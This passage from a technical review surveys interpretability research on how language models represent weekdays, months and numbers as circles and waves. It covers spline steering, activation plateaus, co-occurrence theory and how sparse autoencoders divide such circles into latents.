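Here t measures progress from one day to the next. The seven stretches have 28 coefficients per coordinate. Fourteen conditions make each stretch start and end at the averages for its two days, and fourteen more make the first and second derivatives agree where stretches join, including where the loop closes. These conditions determine the whole curve. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the spline is almost exactly the circle. Halfway between two days, the spline is 0.998 from the centre, while a straight line between them would be 0.90 from it.

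The curve depends only on the seven averages, not on any activations between two days. The same procedure would draw a smooth loop through the averages for seven unrelated words. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes the activations as seven clusters in a circle and the curve as a way to model them.

### Smooth steering near the output

For every ordered pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along the curve from one day to the other in 50 steps, ran the remaining layers at each step, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. The probability moved smoothly from one day to the next in calendar order. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, words other than weekdays had a higher total probability than any single day.

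They also fitted a curve through the seven average output distributions. They first took the square root of each probability, which turns the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, into an ordinary distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

Steering along the activation curve kept the outputs close to this second curve, with a total deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.93 for steering along the straight line. The comparison slightly favours the curved path, because the straight-line method replaced the entire activation and the curved one replaced only 64 components of it. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce the outputs along the second curve. The path they found bent much like the activation curve (R² = 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line).

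These results are good evidence that a curved path is better for steering, but weaker evidence that the weekday circle is continuous. The output curve is also a spline through seven averages, so the outputs treated as natural between two days are themselves interpolated.

Probabilities can also change smoothly along the path when the model has only separate answers and represents no time between the two days. Suppose Monday's logit minus Tuesday's falls steadily from 4 to −4 along the path. If we consider only those two days, Monday's probability is 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway, 12% at three quarters and 2% at the end.

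### Activation plateaus

Steering at an earlier layer leaves more of the network to process the changed activation, which can turn a gradual change into a sudden one. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output of Qwen2 0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

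The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. Models with random weights do not have them, and the jumps between plateaus become sharper with more training and in larger models.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the multilayer perceptrons. Holding the perceptrons' outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The jump was sharper when more layers separated the intervention from the measurement.

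A made-up example shows how a small effect in each layer can build up. Let t be a point's position between two activations, and suppose each layer changes it to 3t² − 2t³. Points at 0%, 50% and 100% stay where they are, and all others move towards the nearer activation. A point at 40% moves to 35% after one layer, 20% after three and 3% after five.

### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline in Llama 3.1 8B, but steered at layer 2, at the token that names the day. They used 140 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". At the end of these sentences, weekday names receive 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% at the end of the arithmetic questions. The difference matters because a prompt that calls for a weekday might force the model to give one of seven answers.

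If a is the original activation, c the average for the day in the sentence, and s(u) the target point on the curve, the new activation is

a + s(u) − c

This changes the day and keeps whatever else the activation contains about the sentence.

Equal movements around the ring changed the output a little near each day and a lot between days, giving seven steps. The activations in later layers followed the same pattern, and the contrast grew with depth. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28, the output changed more smoothly, which matches the earlier result.

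The two studies also steered different information. The late activation, at the end of an arithmetic question, contains the answer. The early activation, at the day's token, contains the starting day, before the model has added the duration. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the early intervention on the arithmetic questions and again found steps. But they could not compare early and late layers at the same token, because steering the starting day no longer worked by layer 22 and steering the answer did not work before layer 18.

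The steps show that most of the network treats the gaps as boundaries between days. The position on the circle could still be continuous, because later layers might round it to the nearest day. To decide whether the circle is continuous or seven separate points, we need to know whether any text produces activations in the gaps.

### Sensitivity at the days and between them

Gupta and colleagues first approached this question indirectly. Earlier plateau studies suggested that activations from real text lie where small changes have little effect. If so, high sensitivity in the gaps between weekdays would suggest that text does not normally produce activations there.

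They measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer 28 activation responds to small changes at layer 2. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number. They calculated this norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, and found seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended beyond the ring, like spokes.

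The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

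The large values in the first row are another way of describing the steps. The last row is more relevant to whether the gaps are unnatural, and the difference there is only 12% in Llama and 30% in Mistral. GPT-2 XL has almost no difference, though its weekdays also lie in calendar order around a ring.

The weekday names might also have produced the pattern, since steering around the ring changes their logits a lot. Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from Llama's output and measured again. The total change became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output directions were no closer to the weekday names' directions than those of random tokens were. The weekday tokens therefore strengthen the pattern but do not fully explain it.

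It is less certain that low sensitivity identifies natural activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The artificial activations they built from the latents of a sparse autoencoder lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. However, Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in several families of models but not in Gemma.

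Researchers also disagree about why plateaus exist. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) suggested that they result from error correction. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions has to suppress the interference between them, so it may cancel small deviations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found plateaus in six models, this time including Gemma 2 9B. The researchers pushed activations towards concepts such as gender and wealth. Their fitted formula implies that a push split evenly between two concepts has to be about 5% larger than a push towards one of them to have the same effect. They found no such difference for random directions. This fits error correction, but the effect is small. A simpler explanation is that any accurate model has to give similar outputs for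 the slightly different activations that similar texts produce.

Gupta and colleagues accept that this uncertainty limits what their sensitivity map can show. Heimersheim co-wrote the weekday paper and all of these plateau studies, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

### Clock times

The next tests used text that might produce points between the seven weekdays. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 different hours, and read the activation at the day's token. The time comes first, so the model has already processed it when it reaches the day.

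The first principal component mostly separated the hours, and the second and third contained the weekday ring. Llama evidently stores the time of day at this token, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring, which contained only 0.2% of the variation among the averages for different hours.

The remaining 0.2% did shift the days as Engels and colleagues had described for Mistral, with early times closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If time moved steadily around the ring through the week, with noon at the centre of each day, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon, about four times the largest shift. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the days by similar amounts, so these small shifts may not represent time.

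Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the shifts. They took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour Llama predicted across 625 ways of writing a time. At the day's token, they moved the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. They compared this with an equally large move along the direction that separates late times from early ones, after removing the part of that direction that runs along the ring.

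| Change at the day's token | Effect on the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | Under 0.02 hours |
| Random direction | Under 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

An effect of 0.02 hours is just over a minute. If the ring represented continuous time, moving halfway to the next day would correspond to 12 hours. Changes of the same size off the ring moved the prediction by more than an hour, so the steps were large enough to matter. This is the clearest evidence against the angle encoding time within a day, because it tests how the model uses the angle and does not rely on plateaus.

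### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the model is unsure which of the two is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences to test this idea, including the ones that brought Llama's activations closer to the centre. The sentences covered every pair of days and ranged from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to the reverse of the first. They read the activations at layer 28.

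For days two apart, the activations' average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius when the sentence favoured both days equally. The activations were only about 0.2 of the spacing between adjacent days from the nearest spoke, much as before. When the wording favoured the other of the two days, between 76 and 95% of the activations lay near that day's spoke.

Averaging the activations would have hidden a split between two weekdays. Suppose that, for an even choice between Monday and Wednesday, half of the activations lie at Monday and half at Wednesday. On a circle of radius 1, their average is at Tuesday's angle, 0.62 from the centre, although no sentence produced a point there. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately.

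Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave similar results. The evidence is strongest for days two or three apart. The groups for neighbouring days overlap too much to separate cleanly, so it's harder to rule out points between them.

Another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues also suggests that uncertainty varies in a direction other than around the ring. They asked Llama 3.1 70B about durations of up to 20 days and grouped the activations by duration. Each group formed a circle with the weekdays in order, and the circles were arranged like a bent cylinder. The model was less certain for longer durations. But the duration itself could have separated the circles, so their positions may not represent uncertainty alone.

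### Weekdays in ordinary text

All of these sentences came from templates, and other contexts might place a day between its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 web excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and the other 32,799 for the test.

At first, the gaps between days seemed to contain points, because each day's activations formed a broad cloud that reached well into them. An activation was typically 0.65 ring radii from its day's average, while neighbouring averages were 0.90 radii apart.

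There are two possible reasons for such a cloud. The context might change the day's position around the ring, or it might shift the whole ring. A news report and an advertisement, for example, could move all seven days in different directions while leaving their arrangement the same. To separate these effects, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final weekday in every excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations:

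h(context, day) − average of h(context, any day)

This removes any shift that all seven days share, but not a rotation, which moves each day in a different direction. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii and the cloud separated into seven clusters, so context mostly moves the ring as a whole. Even if all the remaining scatter ran around the ring, it would amount to about 13 degrees, roughly half the distance from a day to the midpoint between it and the next day.

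This test uses only text that ends in the name of a day, so it would not detect words such as "weekend" in the gaps between days. It also cannot show where a model would place a moment described without naming a day.

### How far the result extends

The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B has seven separate weekday states is stronger than the evidence for a continuous ring. The tests with clock times, uncertainty and ordinary text all support separate states, and none depends on how we interpret sensitivity. But Gupta and colleagues ran these three tests only on Llama, while the early and late shifts came from Mistral. A direct check would be to measure the angles in Mistral, add phrases about the weather, and steer the predicted hour.

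The paper reassesses work by Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and Thomas Fel, who commented on a draft, but neither group appears to have published a reply. Parts of the earlier work don't conflict with the paper. The irreducibility of the weekday feature doesn't depend on continuity, and the interventions of Engels and colleagues still show that Mistral uses a day's angle. A curve can also be a convenient path for steering between days even if the points between them have no meaning of their own. The number of latents a sparse autoencoder needs to cover the circle also depends on whether the gaps between days are occupied.

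Weekdays may be an especially favourable case for finding separate states, because there are only seven of them and text rarely refers to a value in between. Gupta and colleagues make this point and suggest testing a concept that varies continuously, such as colour. Hours and numbers are less clear-cut, because models often receive them as separate tokens, but values such as 14:30 and 27.5 fall naturally between their neighbours. A smooth helix through the activations for whole numbers does not establish that the activation for 27.5 would lie on it, halfway between those for 27 and 28.

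## Why the statistics of text produce circles

Language models learn about the calendar from text, so the order of days and months around their circles must come from how people use these words. A passage that mentions January is more likely to mention February or December than July. Karkada and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this pattern alone puts the months on a circle in a simple word-embedding model that does no calendar arithmetic.

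### From word pairs to vectors

Word-embedding models such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector. They learn only from pairs of words that appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that such a pair consists of the words i and j, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between two words as

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

This is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often. It is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, a standard measure in linguistics called pointwise mutual information, which is 0.69 in the second case.

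Training word2vec approximately amounts to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce the table M. The best vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when M multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. A model with few dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

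Karkada and colleagues then assume that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and February have the same association as November and December, or as December and January. They call this translation symmetry. It makes the months' part of the table circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

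### A worked example with seven days

Suppose each weekday has an association of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the days next to it, 0.3 with days two away and 0.2 with days three away. Monday's row in the table is

1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6

and Tuesday's row is

0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3

Now take the list whose entry for day d is cos(2πkd/7), where k is a whole number. When we multiply a row by this list, the two days at each distance have the same weight, so we can add their cosines first. The identity cos(x − y) + cos(x + y) = 2 cos x cos y turns each sum into a multiple of cos(2πkd/7). The result for day d is therefore λₖ cos(2πkd/7), with

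λₖ = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7)]

Since λₖ is the same for every day, the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. The sine is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors come in pairs, and each pair places the days on a circle of radius √(2λₖ/7).

| k | Eigenvalue | Radius | Share of the variance between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | no circle | 0% |
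| 1 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 11% |

The k = 0 coordinate is the same for every day, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the average. The k = 1 pair then gives the two leading components, and plotting them puts the seven days in calendar order around a circle.

The symmetry guarantees circles, but it doesn't guarantee that the calendar circle is the largest. Suppose the association were 0.2 for consecutive days, 0.6 for days two apart and 0.3 for days three apart. The table would still be circulant and have the same eigenvalues, but 1.25 would now be the eigenvalue for k = 3. The largest circle would place Monday between Wednesday and Saturday. The calendar circle is the largest in the original example because the association declines steadily with distance.

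A word's association with itself matters less. Changing it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so their ranking stays the same. This is useful because in Wikipedia the months' associations with themselves do not follow the curve that fits the other distances.

### Ripples from the higher harmonics

The pairs for k = 2 and k = 3 are higher harmonics, which go around their circles two and three times a week and bend the ring out of its plane. If the third component of a plot is the cosine for k = 2, the ring rises and falls twice in one turn, like the edge of a saddle.

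In Wikipedia, the association between months declines roughly exponentially with the time between them. For a closely spaced cycle with this kind of decline, the nth harmonic has the amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²))

where σ measures how slowly the association declines, in units of half a cycle. The second harmonic is always between half as large as the first and equally large, so the ripples are a substantial part of the shape.

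The ripples are visible in several models. Prieto and colleagues found one in the third component for the months in their word-count autoencoder. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley replotted the weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral 7B. The points rise and fall along the third component, although they look like flat circles from above.

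Years do not wrap around, so their table is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues also showed that the eigenvectors in this case are still waves, but a whole number of cycles no longer fits into the range, and the two leading components trace an open loop. This matches the bent line of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about the wars break the symmetry.

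The higher harmonics also help a linear probe read off a year. No single wave is proportional to the date, but a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for evenly spaced points on a cycle and a large number of components, the squared error of the best such sum falls at least as fast as one over the number of components.

### How well the theory matches real models

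Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings of the 25,000 most common words in the English Wikipedia. They estimated the exponential decline from the word counts and used it to predict the shapes for months and years. The predicted curves closely resemble both the embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". When they treated phrases like "January 1" as single words, all 365 dates followed the predicted waves.

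These comparisons rely mostly on plots. The theory correctly predicts the periods and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. The simple version assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative.

In an independent test, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*) used a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. Replacing the association of each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart explained 87% of the variation. They then compared the four leading components of the embeddings with the predicted circles for k = 1 and k = 2, rotating each plane to fit. The average cosine similarity per month was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names. Consecutive months were typically 31 degrees apart in the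 first plane and 66 degrees apart in the second, compared with 30 and 60 for perfect circles.

"May" does not fit the circle of months well because it is usually a verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components of the word embeddings, while Storan and colleagues first separated the month from the verb. In Gemma 2 2B, the bare word "May" is out of place in every layer, but when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the distortion gradually fades across the layers. A theory based on one fixed vector per word cannot explain this context-dependent correction.

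Storan and colleagues also extended the proof to other symmetries. Their main example is musical chords in 371 chorales by Bach. How often two chords occur together hardly changes if both move up by the same interval, or if a mirror-like inversion swaps major and minor chords. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

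### Removing the month pairs

The months form a circle even without the statistics from passages that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues set the associations between all months to zero in the Wikipedia table and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, again without "May", still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the removed associations.

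This happens because the frequency of many other words varies with the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". If the table contains many seasonal words, the eigenvalues for the yearly cycle grow with their number. Removing the month pairs changes only 144 entries, too few to disturb the leading eigenvectors.

Karkada and colleagues tested this with small tables that contained the twelve months and a few other words, again without any month pairs. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

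The embeddings can fill in the missing associations only because they have fewer dimensions than there are words. With enough dimensions, the model could reproduce the zeros exactly, but with 1,000 it has to keep the patterns that many words share, such as the seasons.

### Why correlated words share dimensions

Compression is also central to the experiments of Prieto and colleagues. Their autoencoder compresses their records of word occurrence, which cover 10,000 common words. It gives each word i a direction wᵢ in a smaller space and rebuilds each record with the same directions:

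x̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the word's own contribution, and the sum over all other words j is the interference from them.

In the usual account of superposition, interference is noise. The network keeps the dot products small, and a negative offset bᵢ pushes the remaining interference below zero, where ReLU removes it. This account comes from experiments with features that occur independently. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) observed that correlated features sometimes merged into one, which hinted at "PCA-like behavior", but it did not develop a theory of these cases.

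Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated words can help a network reconstruct its input. Suppose a network without ReLU or offsets has only two dimensions for the twelve months. It places them evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6, so the dot product of two months is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose also that the input follows a smooth wave through the year, with 1 for January, 0.87 for February and December, and −1 for July. January contributes only 1/6 to its own reconstruction, but the other eleven months contribute 5/6, so the network returns exactly 1 for January.

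Real inputs are ones and zeros and do not follow such a neat wave, so the reconstruction has errors. The ReLU and the offset can remove some of the interference. In the trained autoencoder, a linear decoder without a ReLU reconstructed the months with an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others.

Both mechanisms affect the reconstruction of "Christmas". When it is the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructs it with a strength of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the real passages that contain "Christmas", interference from words such as "December" brings the value closer to 1. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a passage that lists the months doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

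Sharing dimensions also requires smaller weights. In the example with two dimensions, the squared lengths of the twelve directions add up to 2. If each month had its own direction of length 1, the total would be 12. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing. In the experiments, clusters of related words persisted in larger autoencoders when training included weight decay.

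The circle disappears when there are enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with twelve cyclically correlated features. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs in which the two features pointed in opposite directions, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. In autoencoders for real text, the months' directions also became nearly perpendicular to one another as the number of dimensions grew, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order.

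Nobody knows how many features a large language model stores, so it is hard to say where one falls on this scale. Prieto and colleagues also found a month circle in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words already in the text, which is quite different from predicting the next word.

### Similarity and distance along a concept

The co-occurrence theory starts from word counts and derives a shape. Modell and colleagues start from the shape and ask what distances along it mean. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. For dates, this is the number of days between two dates by the shorter way around the year. They then make two assumptions. The first is that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and continuously. The second is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on distance:

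cosine similarity = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1 as d grows from zero.

These assumptions imply that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small distance d in the concept, the cosine similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. The squared length of the step along the curve is therefore about −2g′(0)d², and its length is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Adding up many small steps gives the same factor for any path. On a circle of radius 1 that represents a week, the factor is 2π/7, or about 0.90 per day.

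A ring with ripples can still preserve distances if we measure them along the ring, not straight across it.

The researchers tested this on dates and colour names in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on the years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance along the curve as the shortest route through these links. For dates, this distance correlated at 0.97 with the time between them. The evidence was weaker for colours arranged by hue.

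The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but the distances between them did not match the number of years separating them. The distances matched much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers placed each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Because the researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

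The two theories differ slightly at very small distances. An exponential decline is at first proportional to the distance, not its square, so it breaks the second assumption. If dates could be arbitrarily close together and every harmonic were included, the curve would be infinitely long. Keeping only the leading components smooths it. This may be one reason the tests on the text embeddings worked only after a projection onto a few components, although Modell and colleagues suggest that the other components contain further aspects of meaning.

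The theorem may be of little use for weekdays, because it concerns continuous paths and there are none between seven separate points. If Gupta and colleagues are right that Llama 3.1 8B has seven separate weekday states, then only the order and spacing of the days are meaningful, not the length of the curve between them.

### Why number embeddings have peaks at 2, 5 and 10

Writers use round numbers such as 20, 50 and 100 more often than their neighbours, so a list of how often each number occurs in text has a strong pattern with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found peaks at these periods both in this list and in the number embeddings of every model they examined that was trained on ordinary text. These models included transformers, recurrent models and older word embeddings such as GloVe.

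Fu and colleagues also explain why a peak does not guarantee that a probe can read a number's last digit. They prove that the power at period 10 and its harmonics measures only how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are. If that power is zero, the averages coincide and a linear probe cannot do better than chance. Even when it is not zero, the representations of numbers that share a last digit may be so spread out that the groups overlap.

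One of their examples places the numbers from 0 to 999 along a line:

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18 and those ending in 4 between 20 and 23, so a probe can separate them perfectly. With B = 31, the numbers ending in 3 are spread from 15 to 3,084 and those ending in 4 from 20 to 3,089. The averages are still 5 apart and the power at period 10 is the same, but the best linear probe does barely better than chance.

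To find out what makes a number's last digit readable by a linear probe, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They first kept the transformer design fixed and changed either the text or how much of it the model could see at once. The table shows the probe's accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| What the transformer learned from | Score for the last digit |
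|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced with sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | about 0 |

The peaks were almost the same in all of these models, even the last one, which could learn only how common each number is. The last digit is readable only if a model is trained on data that shows which words and other numbers occur with each number. No single source of information accounts for the whole score.

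The architecture also matters, as does the optimizer, which is the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Fu and colleagues compared the transformer with an LSTM, which is an older recurrent design, and with two modern recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

| Architecture | Score with the Muon optimizer | Score with the AdamW optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
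| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but other differences between its number embeddings obscured the periodic signal. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's score to 39. The number embeddings of word2vec scored 29.3, so simple co-occurrence statistics make the last digit partly readable but do not account for the transformer's result.

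Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone, and the results depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into groups of three, the models developed peaks at the usual periods, and probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Each group of digits in the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, which favors a periodic code. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

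The periods also depended on the base of the number system. Models trained on addition in base 15 encoded remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. A model trained in base 16 had no such structure. The researchers attribute this to 16, unlike 10 and 15, not being a product of two numbers without a common factor, though a single base is limited evidence for that explanation.

### Circles from the data and circles from a task

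The circles in small networks trained on modular addition cannot come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained such a network on pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with each pair appearing only once, so no number occurred more often with its neighbours than with others. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it calculated the sum from their cosines and sines. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when the researchers kept only the directions for these values and averaged out the rest of the embedding, and to 3% when they removed only those directions.

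Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding because they store a quantity that the model uses. The paper distinguishes these from presence-coding features, which record whether something, such as the word "January", occurs. Presence-coding features can form a circle merely because the words are correlated and the model has to compress them.

A circle can therefore reflect the data without serving any calculation. Word embeddings have a month circle but do not calculate anything with it.

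A circle that begins as a by-product of word statistics can still become useful. Training changes all layers together, so later layers can learn to use a pattern that compression produced in earlier ones. When researchers alter the circle in Mistral 7B, the model's answers to calendar questions change accordingly, whatever the circle's origin. Fu and colleagues found a similar benefit for numbers. A transformer trained on the original text learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than one trained on text with random numbers. But randomizing the numbers also removed everything else the model could have learned about them, so the periodic code may not be the only reason.

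Fu and colleagues leave open whether weekdays and months can also have a periodic pattern that a probe cannot use. Testing this would require activations from many contexts, because with only one embedding per month, there is no variation within each month that could prevent a probe from using the pattern.

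## How a sparse autoencoder splits a circle into many latents

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder adds a single direction to the reconstruction, so the autoencoder has to divide a circle among several latents. Their strengths cannot be negative, so it needs at least three to reach every point on a circle around the origin. A trained autoencoder may use many more, depending on the sparsity penalty, whether activations fill the gaps between the named values, and how much the distance from the centre varies.

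### One or two active latents per point

Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and N latents have decoder directions evenly spaced around it. Neighbouring directions are 2π/N apart, so every point is within π/N of the nearest one. If only the nearest latent is active and φ is the angle between its direction and the point, the best strength is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. Averaging over all points gives

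mean squared error = 1/2 − (N/4π) · sin(2π/N)

The points have length 1 and an average of zero, so this number is also the fraction of variance unexplained.

A second active latent removes the error completely, because any point between two neighbouring directions is a positive combination of them. The cost is a larger sum of strengths, which is what the standard sparsity penalty measures (the L1 penalty). Now let φ be the point's angle from the line halfway between the two directions. Each direction is π/N from that line, so the strengths must satisfy

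(z₁ + z₂) · cos(π/N) = cos φ

The average of cos φ across the gap is sin(π/N)/(π/N), so

mean sum of strengths = tan(π/N) / (π/N)

| Latents on the circle | Mean squared error, one active | Mean sum of strengths, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.065 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 0.023 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

The sum of strengths cannot fall below 1, because unit vectors with a smaller total strength cannot add up to a point at distance 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the average penalty is 0.127 for 4 latents, 0.105 for 8 and 0.1006 for 24. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the loss, but only a little. The error in the second column and the excess over 1 in the third both shrink roughly as 1/N², so doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of each.

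JumpReLU autoencoders penalise the number of active latents, which favours splitting more strongly. If the penalty is 0.1 per active latent, using one latent gives a lower loss than using two wherever sin²φ is below 0.1, which is within about 18 degrees of a decoder direction. With 4 latents, less than half of the circle is that close, and the average loss is 0.17 even if the encoder makes the best choice for every point. With 10 latents, the whole circle is that close, so activating one latent is the best choice at every point, and the average loss is 0.13. With 24 latents, it is 0.106.

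A TopK autoencoder that can activate two latents per point needs only three latents in its dictionary to reconstruct this circle perfectly. But a real activation contains many features, which share the k active latents. Splitting the circle into more latents can let the autoencoder approximate each point with one latent instead of two, which frees the second for another feature.

### Seven separate points

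The calculation changes if the weekdays are seven fixed points with nothing between them. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, can then reconstruct every activation exactly, with only one latent active at a time, at strength 1. Adding an eighth latent brings no further improvement.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this contrast for the L1 penalty. The proof assumes an idealised dictionary whose strengths can take any non-negative values and need not come from a simple encoder. If a point activates two latents, a single latent pointing straight at it could rebuild it equally well with a smaller total strength. The best dictionary of unlimited size therefore has one latent for each half-line that starts at the learned offset and passes through some of the data. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged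 in a flat cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

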